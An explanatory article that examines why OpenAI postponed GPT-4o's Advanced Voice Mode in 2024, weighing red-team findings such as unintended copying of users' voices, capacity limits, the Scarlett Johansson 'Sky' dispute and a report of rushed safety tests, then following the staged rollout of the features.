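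OpenAI wrote in May that it had used what the experts learned to build its safety measures. According to the system card, the testers' recordings showed that one safeguard, the classifier that checks the model's voice, performed unevenly across languages.

But OpenAI had already announced some safeguards on 13 May, before the delay. It said that the model would speak only in preset voices, and that the company had "created new safety systems to provide guardrails on voice outputs". These systems may have included an early form of the voice output classifier. If so, the discovery that GPT-4o could copy its users' voices had already led to a safeguard six weeks before the postponement, and any work left in June was to improve it. OpenAI also knew about the dangers of imitated voices from its work on Voice Engine, so it might have built such a check even if no tester had heard GPT-4o copy a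 user's voice.

OpenAI confirmed in its June statement that the work on refusals was unfinished, but didn't connect this to the testers. Its own staff were also testing the model and could have found the same weaknesses. OpenAI also didn't wait to finish every safeguard, as several were still in development when it published the system card in August.

That leaves the question of whether OpenAI would have released the voice mode in late June if the safety work had been finished. If the three kinds of work ran side by side, the release had to wait for the slowest:

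release date = latest of (safety ready, user experience ready, infrastructure ready)

OpenAI has not published when it finished any of the three tasks, so the safety work may or may not have delayed the release. If, for example, the safety work had finished on 10 July and the infrastructure on 28 July, the testers' findings would have caused plenty of work without delaying the release. If the dates were reversed, the safety work would have caused the last 18 days of the delay.

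The final phase of testing may have contributed to the delay, because it ended at about the time OpenAI asked for another month. Testers in that phase used the finished app, and the extra month would have given engineers time to act on their reports. Under the original plan, the alpha would have started just as testing ended, leaving almost no time for fixes. OpenAI may have expected the last phase to go well, or may have intended to make fixes during the alpha. Alternatively, testers may have continued for a few more days because the release had slipped.

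Red teaming very probably added to the work OpenAI had to do before the launch, but the evidence that it delayed the launch is only circumstantial.

### Capacity and quality

The new voice mode's main attraction was that it answered almost at once. A wait of several seconds is tolerable in written chat but ruins a spoken conversation, so OpenAI had to maintain that speed with millions of people talking to it. Bloomberg gave capacity as much weight as safety in explaining why the launch was delayed.

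A shortage of computers explains the autumn date for the wide release better than it explains the missed June date for the alpha, because a small test group doesn't need enough computers for millions of people. OpenAI may still have wanted to test the alpha on the system it would later expand, and that system may not have been ready. But if computers had been the only problem, the company could presumably have invited fewer people and started on time.

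The same objection can be made to the safety explanation, but it's weaker there. Inviting fewer people makes a rare fault less likely to appear, but a single subscriber who recorded ChatGPT imitating their voice could have shared the clip with millions. A slow response in a small test would have attracted much less attention.

"User experience" is a broad term, and the red teamers probably raised some of the issues it covers. Testers heard GPT-4o speak other languages with a foreign accent, and "improved accents" was one of the changes OpenAI advertised in September. OpenAI also treats needless disconnections as a usability problem, although a safety classifier causes them. Capacity overlaps with safety too, because the voice output classifier has to keep up with the model as it talks. The three reasons are therefore hard to separate, and even someone inside OpenAI would struggle to say how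 many days of the delay each one caused.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to launch on time. Bloomberg called the delay a possible setback in an increasingly crowded market. A company in that position is unlikely to postpone a popular product without a real obstacle, but this doesn't show what the obstacle was.

### The dispute over Sky

Sky was one of five voices OpenAI had offered in the old Voice Mode since September 2023. After the May demonstration, some viewers compared the assistant to the one the actor Scarlett Johansson voiced in the 2013 film *Her*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, encouraged the comparison by posting the single word "her".

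TechRadar's *The ChatGPT ‘Sky’ assistant wasn't a deliberate copy of Scarlett Johansson’s voice* quotes Johansson's "disbelief" at how "eerily similar" Sky's voice was to hers, and reports that she had twice turned down Altman's offers to license her voice. Her lawyers wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI had made Sky. According to Fortune (2024), she said the company then "reluctantly" agreed to take it down. OpenAI withdrew Sky on 19 May, citing respect for her concerns.

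OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives the company's side. Its casting agency issued a call for actors on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions in under a week. The casting team narrowed these to 14 actors, and OpenAI chose five, who recorded their voices in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice on 11 September 2023, and she declined a week later. He contacted her team again on 10 May 2024, three days before the demonstration, to ask whether she would reconsider. Altman apologised to her for not communicating better, but maintained that Sky was never meant to resemble her.

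The Washington Post examined documents and recordings and interviewed people involved in the casting. Its article, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, supports OpenAI's timeline. The actor's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to the actor. In brief recordings of the first voice test, the actor's natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

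This makes it unlikely that OpenAI hired an imitator because Johansson had refused. The head of the American record industry's trade association still thought she might have a strong case, and cited the singer Bette Midler, who turned down Ford and then won in court after the company hired an impersonator for its advertisements. The comparison is weaker because OpenAI hired its actor before approaching Johansson. But Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that Altman's one-word post and his second approach to Johansson would both count against the company.

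The dispute over Sky could have affected the launch. VentureBeat later wrote that the delay came "following" the dispute, which is the correct order of events but doesn't establish a cause. OpenAI had withdrawn Sky more than five weeks before it postponed the release. It had five voices before withdrawing Sky and started Advanced Voice Mode with four, so it doesn't seem to have spent the time recording a replacement.

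Sky might also have mattered in two less direct ways. First, the actors had done extra work for GPT-4o, so the new model may have learned to speak as Sky, and OpenAI would then have had to stop it from doing so. Second, a public row about a stolen voice would have made the accidental copying of users' voices look far worse, and may have persuaded managers to be more careful. OpenAI mentioned neither possibility in its statements. When it announced the delay, it didn't say whether Sky would return, as 9to5Google's *ChatGPT’s upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed* pointed out.

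### The report of rushed safety tests

On 12 July 2024, between the postponement of voice mode and its first release, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hurried its safety work on GPT-4o. The article was about tests of the text version, released in May, for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI had promised to run these tests under a new procedure, the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it.

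According to the Post article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, some members of the safety team felt pressure to finish the tests by a launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. The testers squeezed the work into one week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who spoke to the Post anonymously.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the tests took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Even so, the team member said, "This (was) just not the best way to do it."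 OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

None of this shows that OpenAI rushed the voice tests. The outside testers had been working for about ten weeks when the text version came out, and they continued for roughly six more. OpenAI says in the system card that it ran the catastrophic-risk tests on GPT-4o's text abilities, and that persuasion was the only category it also tested in audio. Still, the article gives a reason not to assume that OpenAI would always postpone a product until its safety staff were comfortable.

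Held also told the Post that OpenAI had withheld some multimedia features "initially to continue our safety work". This directly supports the idea that OpenAI left the voice mode out of the May release for safety reasons. The statement deserves some caution, because Held was answering an accusation of haste and had good reason to mention features that OpenAI had not rushed. It also concerns the decision in May to withhold the features, not the extra month that OpenAI asked for in June.

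Critics may have influenced that later decision. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team working on the dangers of very advanced AI, resigned days after the May launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In June, current and former employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff speak publicly about risks. VentureBeat wrote that the slow release seemed designed to answer such criticism. That is possible, but it's an outsider's reading of OpenAI's motives. The Post's article came out more than two weeks after the postponement, so it can't have contributed to it.

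### What OpenAI held back at first

Altman announced on 25 July that the alpha would begin the following week, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s highly anticipated Advanced Voice could arrive ‘next week’* (2024). It began on 30 July for some Plus subscribers, whom OpenAI notified by email and in the mobile app. Axios (2024) reported that the company would add more people over the following weeks and hoped to reach all subscribers by the autumn. OpenAI didn't explain how it had chosen the first subscribers.

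These subscribers got fewer features than OpenAI had demonstrated in May. They could choose between four preset voices, and the system blocked any other. They couldn't share their phone's camera view or screen with the assistant. They also couldn't get it to sing, though it had sung in the demonstration.

A small release is also another stage of testing. If 65 red teamers held 20 conversations each, they would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, but 5,000 subscribers holding 20 each should encounter it about ten times. (These figures are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish the size of the alpha.) Subscribers also use the feature for their own purposes, so the company can learn more about false alarms from them than from testers' deliberate attacks. But any harm from a fault then falls on real customers.

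The wider release in September added five voices, for a total of nine, as well as custom instructions and memory of earlier conversations. Subscribers in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein had to wait. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024) suggested that the EU's rules on emotion recognition might be why. But those rules ban emotion recognition mainly in workplaces and schools, and OpenAI opened the feature to Plus users in the EU on 22 October, so the explanation is uncertain. The Decoder also found that the assistant still couldn't sing or hum in late September, so the ban that OpenAI had described as a measure for the alpha seems to have continued after the alpha ended.

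Paying subscribers could use Advanced Voice Mode in a web browser from 19 November. Live video and screen sharing followed on 12 December, seven months after the demonstration, though OpenAI again left out most of the European countries at first. It set daily limits on both features for every plan.

The long wait for video suggests that a missing feature is not always a sign that red teamers had found something wrong. Testers in the final phase were already using live video in June, so it worked well enough to test almost six months before its release. OpenAI had said only that it was working on video separately. The daily limits suggest that the cost of running it was at least part of the difficulty. OpenAI later released GPT-Live without live video too.
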